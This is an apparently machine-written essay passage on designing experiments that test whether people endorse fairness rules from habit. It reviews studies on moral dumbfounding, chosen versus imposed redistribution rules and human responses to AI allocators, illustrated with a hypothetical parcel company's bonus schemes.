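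Yet all 21 remained unconvinced that there would be no bad consequences. The researchers asked 17 of them why they had dropped reasons they still believed, and all 17 agreed that they should not have done so. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. The interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

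A third study, with 53 students, used separate surveys to record judgments and the beliefs that might support them. Fourteen students accepted that the siblings had come to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm was acceptable if it harmed nobody. Only four of these had condemned the act. When the researchers interviewed them, one withdrew her judgment, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth kept both his judgment and the principle that conflicted with it. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, although the figure depends heavily on four interviews.

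Later research suggests that this estimate is too low. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier studies by McHugh's group, one of which replicated the original interviews. Another found that the criteria used by Royzman and colleagues had wrongly excluded people from the count half of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for the group's own criteria. With their own criteria, the researchers still found dumbfounded people whose judgments did not seem to rest on unstated beliefs about harm or norms. But McHugh and colleagues accept that dumbfounding is probably less common than the first report suggested.

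The dispute affects what the parcel company should ask and tell its workers. Suppose an argument for equal shares assumes that nobody would slack off, and a worker who favors proportional shares has no reply. She may be unable to answer the argument, or she may think that people obviously would slack off but that the researcher has ruled out that reply. The company should ask workers whether they believe each argument's factual claims, and tell them they can repeat reasons they have already given.

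### Reversing the proposal

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a useful counterargument for detecting status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. Their main example was raising human intelligence through technology. Someone who thinks this would be bad should consider whether lowering intelligence would also be bad. If she thinks it would, she is claiming that the present level is about the best available, and she needs to explain why. She may have a good explanation, such as the drawbacks or risks of changing anything. If she has none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

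The test works best on quantities that can go up or down without any obvious stopping point. If a company divides 30 percent of its bonus by output and the rest equally, workers who reject both 20 and 40 percent will find it hard to say why 30 is special. The test works less well on equal shares, because a worker who opposes giving more to either fast or slow packers can simply say that everyone should get the same.

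For the packing teams, the company could instead reverse the direction of the proposed change. It would ask everyone to advise two other teams. One has always shared its bonus equally and is considering proportional shares. The other has always used proportional shares and is considering equal ones. Someone who thinks equal shares are fairer should advise the first team to keep its rule and the second to change. Someone who advises both teams to keep their rules is favoring whichever rule is already in place.

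A worker might have good reasons for that advice, since people may have planned their spending around their bonuses. The company could therefore add that at the end of the year, entirely new workers will replace both teams, and that they have made no such plans and have no experience of either rule. Anyone who still wants each new team to keep its predecessor's rule needs another reason.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test for people who think that changing a quantity in either direction would be bad. People imagine that something outside anyone's control is about to change the quantity, and they must decide whether to counteract it. Suppose fast packers on a proportional-share team earn $60 a month more than slow ones. A worker opposes dividing half of the bonus equally, which would cut the difference to $30. The researcher asks her to imagine that a new contract for awkward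 parcels will slow the slow packers down even more and raise the difference to $120. The researcher then asks whether she would now divide half of the bonus equally to keep the difference at $60.

If she would, the researcher asks what should happen when the contract ends and the old parcels return. Keeping the new arrangement would then leave a difference of $30, the result she originally rejected. If she would keep it, she apparently has no lasting objection to a $30 difference, and she has to explain why the team shouldn't adopt the arrangement today. If she would go back to fully proportional shares, her preference for the $60 difference is consistent, but it could still come from habit.

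The company could add the two-team question to the session for a random half of the workers. If C is 0.4 among those who get it and 0.6 among the rest, part of the gap probably came from favoring whichever rule was already in place. Workers can also take the question as a hint that keeping both rules is the wrong answer, so the company should check whether the effect lasts a month.

### Scoring the reasons

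The main result, C, comes from how workers divide money and does not depend on judging their explanations. The explanations can still help show why the gap closed or remained, if the company scores them carefully.

The raters should not know which rule a worker lived under. Hall and colleagues removed the experimenters' words and any explicit mention of the direction of a rating from the transcripts before passing them on. The company would have to remove phrases such as "on my team we all get the same". It should also fix the categories before anyone reads the answers, because raters who invent them along the way may choose ones that suit the result they expect. Five categories would probably be enough:

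- The worker gives a reason that answers the argument.
- She gives a reason that does not address it.
- She appeals to the rule being normal or familiar.
- She says that the rule is fair without giving a reason.
- She admits that she has no reason.

At least two people should score each answer independently, and the company should report how often the scorers agree. Hall and colleagues counted an explanation as supporting a side only if all three raters thought it did, and put explanations the raters disagreed on in a separate category.

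Short answers are easy to misjudge. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, ten students gave reasons of their own, but six of them began with a bare statement such as "It's immoral". When the interviewer asked for more, all six explained that the act broke a rule they considered binding. A rater who saw only their first answers would have recorded them as having no reasons. McHugh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting people as dumbfounded only if they say that they can't think of a reason. This criterion is clearer, but it misses people who are too embarrassed to admit that.

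Articulate workers also have an advantage. A former teacher might write three paragraphs on luck and effort, while a packer working in her second language writes "same job, same money", which may reflect just as much thought. This advantage distorts judgments about which individuals hold their view reflectively, but not the comparison between groups, because random assignment spreads articulate people evenly across them on average. Raters should therefore score what a reason says and ignore its length and style, and workers should be able to answer aloud in whatever language they prefer.

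A list of reasons to choose from, like the one in the interviews about the siblings, would help workers who struggle to write. But it may also give them reasons they had never considered, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people can easily adopt such reasons. Researchers could first ask an open question, to record the reasons each worker can give unaided, and then show the list.

### When practised reasons protect a habit

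Suppose the gap is still 38 points a month after the arguments, so that C is 0.95. The workers may have thought carefully about their rules, or they may just have had practice defending them. Those on proportional-share teams may have spent six months telling new colleagues that people who pack more deserve more, and answering complaints from slow packers, and so may already have had replies to the researchers' objections. If the lottery had put them on equal-share teams, they might have had equally good replies in defense of equal shares.

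Their endorsement could then be both habituated and reflective. A high C cannot settle the philosophical question of whether originating in habit discredits the endorsement. It also cannot show whether the reasons they give are what sustain their view, since people can memorize replies without ever considering whether those replies are good.

The company can test this by changing the facts that a stated reason depends on. Suppose a packer says equal shares are fair because output depends on which shelves people get. A few weeks later, she divides a bonus among four strangers who rotate through all the shelves, so none has an advantage. If luck with shelves was her reason, she should now be more willing to reward output. If she divides the money equally again, either she has another reason or the one she gave had little influence on her judgment.

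Many people have several reasons for the same view, so a single unchanged division is weak evidence that a packer is defending a habit. She should have a chance to give any other reason she has, and the company can then devise a case in which that reason doesn't apply either. If she keeps finding new reasons for the same equal split as each old one stops applying, she looks much more like someone defending a habit. But she may believe that people who work together should be paid the same, whatever the circumstances. No change in the facts about shelves or effort would count against that principle, so this method cannot distinguish it from habit.

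## Comparing imposed rules with rules people discussed and chose

In the counterargument test, workers reason about a rule after they have lived under it. Researchers can also have workers do the reasoning first. In the parcel company, half of the teams would discuss how to divide the bonus and choose a rule before the six months began, while managers would impose the same rule on the other half. If living under a rule is enough to make people endorse it, both halves should end up equally supportive. If reasoning beforehand matters, the teams that discussed the rule should be more supportive, or surer of their view.

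Whether the two halves endorse the rule equally or differently, the result would not settle whether workers endorse it only because they are used to it. Workers under an imposed rule can think about it on their own, which would make their endorsement similar to that of workers who discussed and chose the rule, and they may need longer than six months to get used to it, in which case a difference would remain.

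### Four principles and a spelling task

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1990), in *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, made this comparison with groups of five students, and their book *Choosing Justice* (1992) gives the details. Participants first read about four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
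- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum (a "floor constraint").
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes (a "range constraint").

Participants had to pass a test on these principles. They knew they would later earn money at a task, but not what the task was, so they could not work out which principle would favor them. Eighteen groups then discussed the principles and chose one, 13 unanimously and five by majority vote. The other ten groups had no discussion, and the experimenters imposed a floor constraint on them.

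The imposed floor was $9,900 a year, the average of the floors that groups had chosen in earlier experiments without a work task. Fifteen of the 18 choosing groups also adopted a floor, sometimes together with a range constraint. The 13 floors they stated in dollars averaged $10,750 but ranged from $3,600 to $23,400, so the chosen rules only roughly matched the imposed one.

Everyone then worked for three rounds of four minutes, correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. They earned 25 cents for each of the first four corrections, $1.50 for each of the next four and $3 for each after that. A dollar earned in a round counted as $8,320 a year, so the imposed floor was worth about $1.19 per round. Someone who made four corrections earned $1 and received another 19 cents, while someone who made five earned $2.50 and paid tax. Everyone who earned more than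 the floor paid the same percentage in tax, just enough to fund the transfers.

Redistribution cost little because the floor was so low. If five people made 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 corrections, the first would need 69 cents to reach the floor. The other four would have earned $19 between them, so the transfer would take 3.6 percent of their earnings. Their continued support for such a rule would be less impressive than support for one that took a third of their pay.

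### Support, confidence and satisfaction

Participants ranked the four principles before the work began and after each round. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how sure they were of their ranking and how satisfied they were with the rule in force.

Support for the floor constraint hardly changed. Of the 21 groups that worked under a plain floor constraint, 11 had chosen it and ten had it imposed on them. Among their 105 participants, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 did so afterwards. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no significant loss of support in either kind of group or among the taxpayers.

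Living under the rule cannot have created most of this support, because it existed before the first round. The booklet for groups that decided unanimously may have encouraged the support, since it opened by describing income as partly the result of genetic and social accidents, and redistribution as a way to deal with them. The experimenters imposed only one rule, the one most people already preferred. Without groups assigned to a less popular rule, we can't calculate a tracking effect or tell whether people would have got used to a rule they initially disliked.

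The floor constraint was also popular in the earlier experiments. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, restate the results of 34 of those groups, of which 23 chose the floor constraint and seven failed to agree on anything. They repeated the task with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 chose it. The agents converged more than people did, partly because of how the human sessions were run. According to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, all the groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly made them vote after five minutes. Among groups that did agree, 85 percent of human groups and 97 percent of AI groups chose the floor constraint.

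The ratings of confidence and satisfaction did differ between people who had chosen their rule and people who had not:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Before work | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, chosen rule | 3.97 | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.13 |
| Confidence, imposed rule | 3.46 | 3.72 | 3.69 | 3.67 |
| Satisfaction, chosen rule | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.90 |
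| Satisfaction, imposed rule | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.60 |

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's averages, the difference in confidence was largest before the work began, at 0.51 points, and was 0.46 after the last round, although they write that it grew as people experienced the rule. They describe the first difference as only marginally significant, at the 7.7 percent level, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.7 percent, so the higher figure is probably a misprint. Most of the extra confidence therefore seems to have come from discussing and choosing the rule, not from experiencing it. Experience may have added something in the groups that decided unanimously, whose confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 over the three rounds.

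The satisfaction ratings look more like habituation, but the apparent rise under the imposed rule could come entirely from a change in who answered. The gap halved from 0.61 to 0.30 points and was no longer significant at the end, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute to the three rounds of experience. However, their averages for the imposed groups cover only 15 people on the first three occasions and 42 on the last. If the original 15 still averaged 3.33, the other 27 would need to average only 3.75 to produce the final figure of 3.60.

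These comparisons also treat every participant as a separate observation. People who have just discussed a decision influence one another, so 28 groups provide much less evidence than 140 independent people would.

### Effort under the rule

People who had chosen their rule also improved more at the task. They averaged 5.8 corrections in the first round and 7.0 in the last, compared with 5.7 and 6.0 under the imposed rule. The difference came mainly from people who received transfers. Recipients who had helped choose the rule went from 3.7 to 5.4 corrections, while recipients under the imposed rule fell from 3.2 to 3.1.

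One explanation is that the discussion made groups friendlier. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reject this because a friendlier group should have worked harder from the first round, and taxpayers should have worked harder too. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a low producer may feel no obligation to the group until she sees the others give up money for her.

*Disincentives from Redistribution* (Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, 2019) later tested the effect of a vote using a much heavier tax. The experiment put 240 students in Copenhagen into groups of three and had them add up rows of digits for 20 minutes. Each correct sum earned one point, and the sums got longer. At any time, a participant could stop for good and earn one point every 15 seconds for doing nothing. Participants would therefore earn the most by continuing until a sum took more than 15 seconds.

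In a second 20-minute phase, some groups faced a 60 percent tax on income from work, with the proceeds divided equally among their three members. A participant kept 0.4 of each point earned and got back a third of the other 0.6, or 0.2, so each sum now earned 0.6 points. It therefore made sense to stop once a sum took more than 9 seconds. For 60 of the students, a random draw decided whether their group had the tax, while the other 180 voted on it. The procedure included no group discussion.

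After adjusting for changes in output in groups without the tax, the imposed tax reduced output by 32.7 percent and the tax that groups had voted for reduced it by 11.8 percent. People under the chosen tax kept producing well past the point where stopping would have paid them more.

This is strong evidence that a vote can change how people respond to a rule, but the experiment measured how much people worked, not whether they endorsed the rule. People may work hard under a tax they consider unfair because they don't want to let the others down. Sausgruber and colleagues also cite two other studies that found no benefit from letting people choose.

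### Groups that choose a rule already like it

Only 35 percent of the voting groups in Copenhagen accepted the tax. In those groups, 68 percent of members had voted for it, compared with 29 percent in the groups that rejected it. These groups with more supporters might have worked harder under the tax even if someone had imposed it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that participants who ranked their group's rule first raised their output from 5.4 to 6.9 corrections, while the rest went from 5.2 to 5.0. A comparison of chosen with imposed rules will therefore favor the chosen rules if the groups that chose them had more supporters to start with.

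Groups that choose a rule may already differ from groups that reject it, and randomly assigning which groups vote does not remove this difference. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) solved this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* by having everyone vote and letting a computer override some groups' votes at random. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma and voted on whether to fine a player who defected while the other cooperated. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had imposed it. The fine still increased cooperation more when participants had chosen it.

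The parcel company could do the same. Suppose 60 percent of all workers vote for equal shares. The company follows some teams' votes and lets a draw decide for the others. After six months, the teams with equal shares give these invented results:

| Origin of the rule | Members who voted for equal shares | Endorsement among those who voted for | Endorsement among those who voted against | Overall endorsement |
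|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own vote | 80% | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| A draw that overrode the vote | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |

The overall difference is 13 points, but the teams whose votes counted contain more people who favored equal shares from the start. If they had the same mix as the whole workforce, their endorsement would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 45 = 69 percent. Making the vote binding therefore added 5 points, and the other 8 came from selection.

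*The Democracy Effect* uses this kind of reweighting. It confirmed the effect in Dal Bó and colleagues' data but found none in an experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may matter most when people depend on one another, perhaps because they learn from the vote what to expect from the rest of the group.

Sausgruber and colleagues also tried to measure selection, and attributed to it only about 2 percent of the effect on overtime, meaning work past the most profitable stopping point. However, their calculation compares groups that accepted the tax with groups that rejected it. Nobody in the imposed groups had voted, so the researchers could not compare supporters who got the tax through a vote with supporters who had it imposed on them. The remaining 98 percent therefore includes any effect the tax would have had without a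 vote.

If the company overrides a vote, workers who voted may resent the imposed rule more than workers who were never asked, which would make the chosen rule look better by comparison. The company should tell everyone before the vote that a random draw may decide the rule instead, and it should include some teams that never vote.

### Discussion without a vote

Even a perfect correction for selection would not show that reasons caused the difference in endorsement. People who choose a rule may defend it because it is theirs, or accept it because they consider voting legitimate. They also learn that most of the group supports it. Any of these could raise endorsement in someone who has never considered an argument against the rule.

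The Copenhagen results suggest that such effects can be large. Twenty participants voted against the tax but got it because the other two members of their group wanted it. They responded to it much as its supporters did. Their overtime rose by 32 seconds per screen of three sums, compared with 43 seconds among people who had voted for the tax and got it. Sausgruber and colleagues suspect that majority support made the tax seem more legitimate.

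To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need groups that discuss the rules but do not choose between them. In the parcel company, half of the teams would discuss equal and proportional shares for an hour. The other half would discuss packaging waste for the same time, so that teammates in both halves got to know each other equally well. A draw would then assign each team one of the two rules. The company would announce the draw before the meetings so that nobody expected the discussion to decide the rule.

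The company would calculate the tracking effect, T, separately for the two sets of teams because a discussion, like the counterarguments, could change overall support without reducing T. If T is 40 points among workers who discussed packaging and 25 among those who discussed the bonus, thinking about the alternatives in advance made people less likely to come to support whichever rule they got. If T is 40 points in both, the discussion had no such effect.

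A third set of teams could discuss the bonus and then vote, with a random draw overriding some of the votes. The company could then measure what choosing a rule adds to discussing it by comparing these teams with those that only discussed the bonus, among workers with the same rule and the same mix of initial opinions. It should record each worker's opinion privately before and after the meeting. Otherwise it could mistake a change of opinion caused by a persuasive colleague at the meeting for an effect of six months under the rule.

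## Experiments in which an AI system makes the allocation

The parcel company could have software divide the bonus. Managers differ in how strictly they apply a rule, and one might quietly top up a slow packer's share, but software would treat every team alike. In recent experiments, an AI system divides money or work, or participants believe that it does. Each experiment below contains part of the design for testing habituation, but none assigns people to different fairness rules through an AI and then withdraws the rules. Most vary who makes the decision and keep the rule the same.

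### Working for an algorithm

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarizes a field experiment that Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. In February 2023, they invited 2,375 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 1,502 of them completed the final survey. After a first survey, workers could continue with one of two jobs, either cataloging short texts for $1 or rating the tone of comments for $3. The second job supposedly suited people good at seeing the bigger picture.

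Margalit and Raviv randomized which workers got the better job and whether workers were told that an algorithm or a named member of the hiring team had made the choice. Everyone then did the same work regardless of job title, reading a set of eight expert comments that was mostly favorable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently different employer asked the workers whether they supported using predictive algorithms instead of people for public decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps. The apparent change of employer reduced the risk of demand effects.

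Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. But they supported AI in public policy about as much as other workers did. The estimated differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 points on an index of support, and none was statistically significant. It also made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the better job or the worse one.

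Workers who read favorable comments about AI became about 0.044 points more supportive of it than those who read about fashion. When the decision was where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, favorable comments raised support for using AI by 12 percentage points and critical ones lowered it by 8. Even initial skeptics became more supportive after reading favorable comments. Views on parole and other punishments hardly changed.

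The lack of an effect from working for the algorithm is fairly informative because the margin of error around the largest estimate extends only to about 0.025 points, a little over half the effect of the favorable comments. Most workers had also noticed who assigned them. Over 73 percent in the algorithm group correctly identified it afterwards, and a worker in the other group complained that "Daniel is clueless about me."

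Margalit and Raviv's experiment varied who made the decision, not which fairness rule applied. They told every group that the better job went to the workers judged most suitable, but they assigned it at random. The final survey asked who should make public decisions, so it did not measure whether workers endorsed that rule. To measure a tracking effect, Margalit and Raviv would have had to give the better job to the most suitable workers in one group and, say, to the first to apply in another. They could then have asked everyone which method was fairer.

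The final survey cannot show whether an effect of exposure persisted, although it resembles a withdrawal test because it came after the job had ended. Workers' views did not differ by decision maker even immediately after the job, so the share of the effect that persisted would have a denominator of about zero. The comments also did not serve as a counterargument test, because seven of the eight comments about AI leaned the same way.

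Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, did ask people to choose a fairness rule. In their laboratory experiment, participants ran an imaginary employment agency with a limited number of places in a job coaching program. An algorithm predicted who would find work after the coaching, and everyone it expected to succeed got a place. Participants could judge the results for white and Black job seekers by four measures:

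| What the measure compares | White | Black | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, as a share of all job seekers | 77% | 72% | 5 |
| Places among those who would find work with coaching | 78% | 69% | 9 |
| Places among all job seekers | 88% | 67% | 21 |
| Places that led to work, as a share of all job seekers | 69% | 46% | 23 |

The same decisions look nearly even-handed by the first measure and very unequal by the last, so choosing a measure is much like choosing a rule. Kandul and colleagues gave some randomly selected participants guidance based on utility, meaning how much a decision benefits or harms a person. They told these participants to consider what each group stood to gain and who deserved a place, given the program's cost. Participants who received this guidance chose different measures from those who did not.

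This is closer to a counterargument test than to an exposure stage, because participants considered reasons but did not live under any of the rules. It is only a partial test, because the guidance presented one way of thinking about fairness without the objections to it. The researchers had derived the last measure in the table from that way of thinking, so anyone who chose it after the guidance may have been following the researchers' lead.

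### Behavior that continues after the AI has gone

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) came closer to a withdrawal test in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU, their university. Participants played the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it bargaining game that Herz and Taubinsky also used. The researchers told some of them that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These participants rejected more unfair offers than the others did, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers concluded that the behavior had become habitual.

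An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes the game in detail. Participants responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people, which offered them between $1 and $6. In the training groups, a picture of a webcam reminded participants that an AI was learning from their answers. Some of them expected to meet the AI in a later session, while others knew that only other people would meet it. Both groups rejected unfair offers about equally often, so self-interest was probably not the main motive. Rejecting an offer also cost participants little. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

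These experiments gave people a purpose and later removed it, but did not assign them a fairness rule. They measured refusals that cost money, as with the reservation wages in Zurich. Researchers could calculate a persistence share from the rejections in the two sessions, but it would describe how long people keep acting like teachers, not how long they endorse a rule they have lived under.

It is also doubtful that the persistence shows habit. The earlier version of the game took about six minutes and included only about a dozen unfair offers, which gave participants little practice from which to form a habit. They may instead have remembered refusing $2 and wanted to be consistent. Teaching an AI to be fair may also have prompted them to think about which offers are fair, in which case they kept a view they had reached by reflection. Those who expected to meet the AI they had trained might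 have been especially annoyed if it still offered them $2.

Researchers could test for habit by varying the amount of training. If people reject more unfair offers in the second session after 120 training rounds than after 12, practice probably matters. Researchers could also change the setting, for example by having participants divide chores instead of money. A habit of refusing small dollar amounts should carry over to chores less well than a general view about fair division. Neither result would be conclusive, because more training also gives people more time to think and some habits are broad.

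Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. If the AI learned to accept $2 out of $10, a participant who later proposed that split could keep $8. Someone training it for their own use would therefore earn the most, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. Participants rejected such offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

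This fits the idea of habit, but only if deliberation is treated as the pursuit of money. A participant could think carefully, realize that accepting would pay more, and still refuse because she doesn't want to teach a machine to accept unfairness. Asking some participants to explain each decision before making it would be a more direct test. If they rejected fewer unfair offers than participants who answered immediately, intuition would be a better explanation for the rejections.

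People's experience of an AI can also affect how they treat other people afterwards. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,425 participants in total. In the first game, either an AI or a person treated the participant unfairly. In the second, the participant could give up some of their own reward to punish a human player who had acted selfishly.

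| Experiment | Participants | Punished after unfair treatment by an AI | Punished after unfair treatment by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

In all four experiments, people punished less after an AI had treated them unfairly. Punishment was much more common in the last three experiments, which added a fair player to the second game, so the useful comparisons are within each row. The third experiment used real payoffs in the second game. Its first game divided time spent on tasks, which suggests that the effect is not limited to money.

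Zhang, Kyung and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a person, which reduced their desire to punish injustice. Cian, Longoni and Kyung, three of the researchers, describe the result in an article for The Conversation as a kind of desensitization to others' bad behavior. But both groups in this comparison had just been treated unfairly. The AI may have made people more indifferent, or the unfair person may have made them angrier and more eager to punish. A group that went straight to the second game would help distinguish these explanations.

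These experiments randomly assigned the allocator and measured a costly choice after the allocation. They did not vary the fairness rule, and less punishment does not necessarily mean approval. Packers might complain less about unequal bonuses when software calculates them because they see nobody to blame, even if they still consider the bonuses unfair. The company could easily mistake this for endorsement.

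An AI label does not always make a difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people in a group with a computer-controlled player described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. The computer-controlled player always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

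Among the 236 participants in the final sample, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a formal test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more. Participants then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly with another member of their group. The label had no significant effect on whether they cooperated or on their ratings of how appropriate different contributions were.

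In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, people who contributed more in the first game tended to cooperate more in the second, which the paper describes as a measure of norm persistence. But the first game had not produced clearly different norms, since groups contributed about the same amount whether the computer-controlled player gave everything or nothing. The correlation may therefore only reflect that generous people were generous in both games. Peysakhovich and Rand avoided this problem by teaching one group to cooperate and the other to defect before measuring what carried over.

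The evidence about the label is also weaker for the second game than for the first. With 114 people in one condition and 122 in the other, the margin of error for a difference in cooperation rates is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as most in the indifference experiments. Participants saw only the group's total contributions, so they could not tell what the supposed AI had done. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more if participants could tell.

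### The same split from a person and from a machine

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, made the allocator's choices fully visible. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds between a decision maker and a passive recipient. Half read that a person had made the division, and half that a person had delegated it to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As in Krupka and Weber's method, participants could earn extra money by matching the most common answer.

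Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, got lower ratings when the language model made them. People chose from four evenly spaced ratings between −1 and 1, and the average for an equal split was 0.196 points lower for the language model. This is roughly what would happen if three in ten people lowered their rating by one step. The difference was about as large when the recipient got £4. When the recipient got £8, it was only 0.063 points and not statistically significant.

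In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer of $6 or more out of $10 when it came from a language model. For low offers, the identity of the proposer made no significant difference. Participants also did not object to a language model refusing an offer on a person's behalf.

 

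These results are compatible with those of Treiman and colleagues, whose participants were about equally likely to accept an offer from an AI as from another person. The offers in that study never exceeded $6, and Niszczota and Antoniou found a difference mostly above that amount. Another difference between the studies is that Treiman and colleagues recorded what participants did, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou paid participants to predict what most others would call appropriate. Neither study gave participants time to get used to a rule.

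People can also prefer a machine as the decision maker and still like its decisions less. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person, yet they rated human decisions more favorably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideals of fairness. Asking workers whether they approve of software dividing the bonus may therefore get a different answer from asking whether the resulting bonuses are fair, and neither answer shows whether they endorse equal shares as a rule.

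### Keeping the allocator the same

The same split may look less fair when a machine makes it, so the parcel company must not let the allocator vary with the rule. Suppose managers divide the bonus in the equal-share teams and software divides it in the proportional-share teams. The rules have no effect on anyone's opinion, but 55 percent of workers with a manager endorse equal shares, compared with 40 percent of workers with software. The company would calculate a tracking effect of 15 percentage points, even though the whole difference came from who or what made the split.

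Using software in both groups removes this error. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for the software would work less well, because the difference that Niszczota and Antoniou found depended on the split. It was about three times as large for an equal division as for one that gave the recipient £8. Automation could therefore reduce approval more for a rule that often produces equal payments than for one that doesn't.

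With software in both groups, however, the company learns only how people respond to rules that software applies. To find out whether they respond similarly to managers, it needs four groups. The following invented results show the percentage of workers in each group who endorse equal shares:

| Who divides the bonus | Under equal shares | Under proportional shares | Tracking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
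| Managers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Software | 58% | 33% | 25 points |

Here, workers' views follow the rule less closely when software applies it. One possible reason is that they take a manager's rule as advice but give software less authority. Comparing the software teams under equal shares with the manager teams under proportional shares would give a difference of 28 points, but this would not be the tracking effect for either allocator, because the two groups differ in both rule and allocator.

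The fairness task also has to be the same for everyone. If it asks workers to rate a split between strangers, it should specify who made the split, or workers may imagine whichever allocator they are used to. Having workers divide the money themselves mostly avoids this problem. The company should also keep the same allocator when it withdraws a rule. If it replaces the software with a manager at the same time, a change in the gap could come from the withdrawal or from the new allocator.

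Workers may also think that the software learns from them. Participants in the training experiments gave up money to influence an AI that other people would encounter. Packers who believe that the bonus software learns from their complaints or survey answers might likewise exaggerate their objections to influence it. The company should tell them that the rule is fixed for the six months and that the software does not learn from anything they say, and make sure that both statements are true.

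The experiments differ in how much of the design they contain:

| Study | What differed between groups | Measurement after it ended | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Raviv | Algorithm or person assigning work, good or bad outcome, information | Yes, 4 to 7 days later | Support for AI in public decisions |
| Kandul and colleagues | Guidance about fairness | No separate withdrawal stage | Choice of fairness measure and fairness ratings |
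| Treiman and colleagues (2024) | Belief that answers trained an AI | Yes, in a second session | Refusal of unfair offers |
| Zhang, Kyung and colleagues | Unfair treatment by an AI or a person | Yes, in a second game | Costly punishment |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Human or AI label, and the player's strategy | Yes, in a second game | Cooperation and ratings of appropriateness |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Person or language model making or refusing a split | No exposure to withdraw | Beliefs about what others consider appropriate |
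| *Ruled by robots* | Person or algorithm redistributing money | No withdrawal stage | Preferred decision maker and ratings of decisions |

No experiment in the table has people live under different fairness rules and later measures whether they still endorse them. The closest is the 2024 training study, which removed the reason for a behavior and found that the behavior continued. A version for allocation rules could have one AI divide earnings equally in some groups and in proportion to output in others, then stop dividing them altogether.

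## Joining the tests in one study

The parcel company can run all three tests on the same workers. It first draws lots to give each team equal shares, proportional shares or no bonus. Six months later, it draws lots again to decide which workers hear the arguments about bonus rules and which discuss packaging waste, and then which teams keep their bonus and which lose it. This creates four groups under each rule, since workers in either discussion may keep or lose the bonus. Those who discuss packaging and keep the bonus show how the gap would have changed without the arguments or the loss of the bonus.

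Teammates share the bonus, so whole teams have to keep or lose it together. But the company can split each team between the two discussions. Comparing teammates with each other then removes the effect of differences between teams, such as a popular supervisor. The drawback is that a month later, some of those who discussed packaging will have heard the arguments from teammates over lunch, so the arguments' lasting effect will look smaller than it was.

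| When | What happens | Who does the fairness task |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the draw | Workers hear about the study and decide whether to join | Everyone |
| First week of the rules | Teams learn their rule and start working under it | A random quarter of workers |
| Month 6 | Each worker attends a session on bonus rules or on packaging | Everyone, before and after the session |
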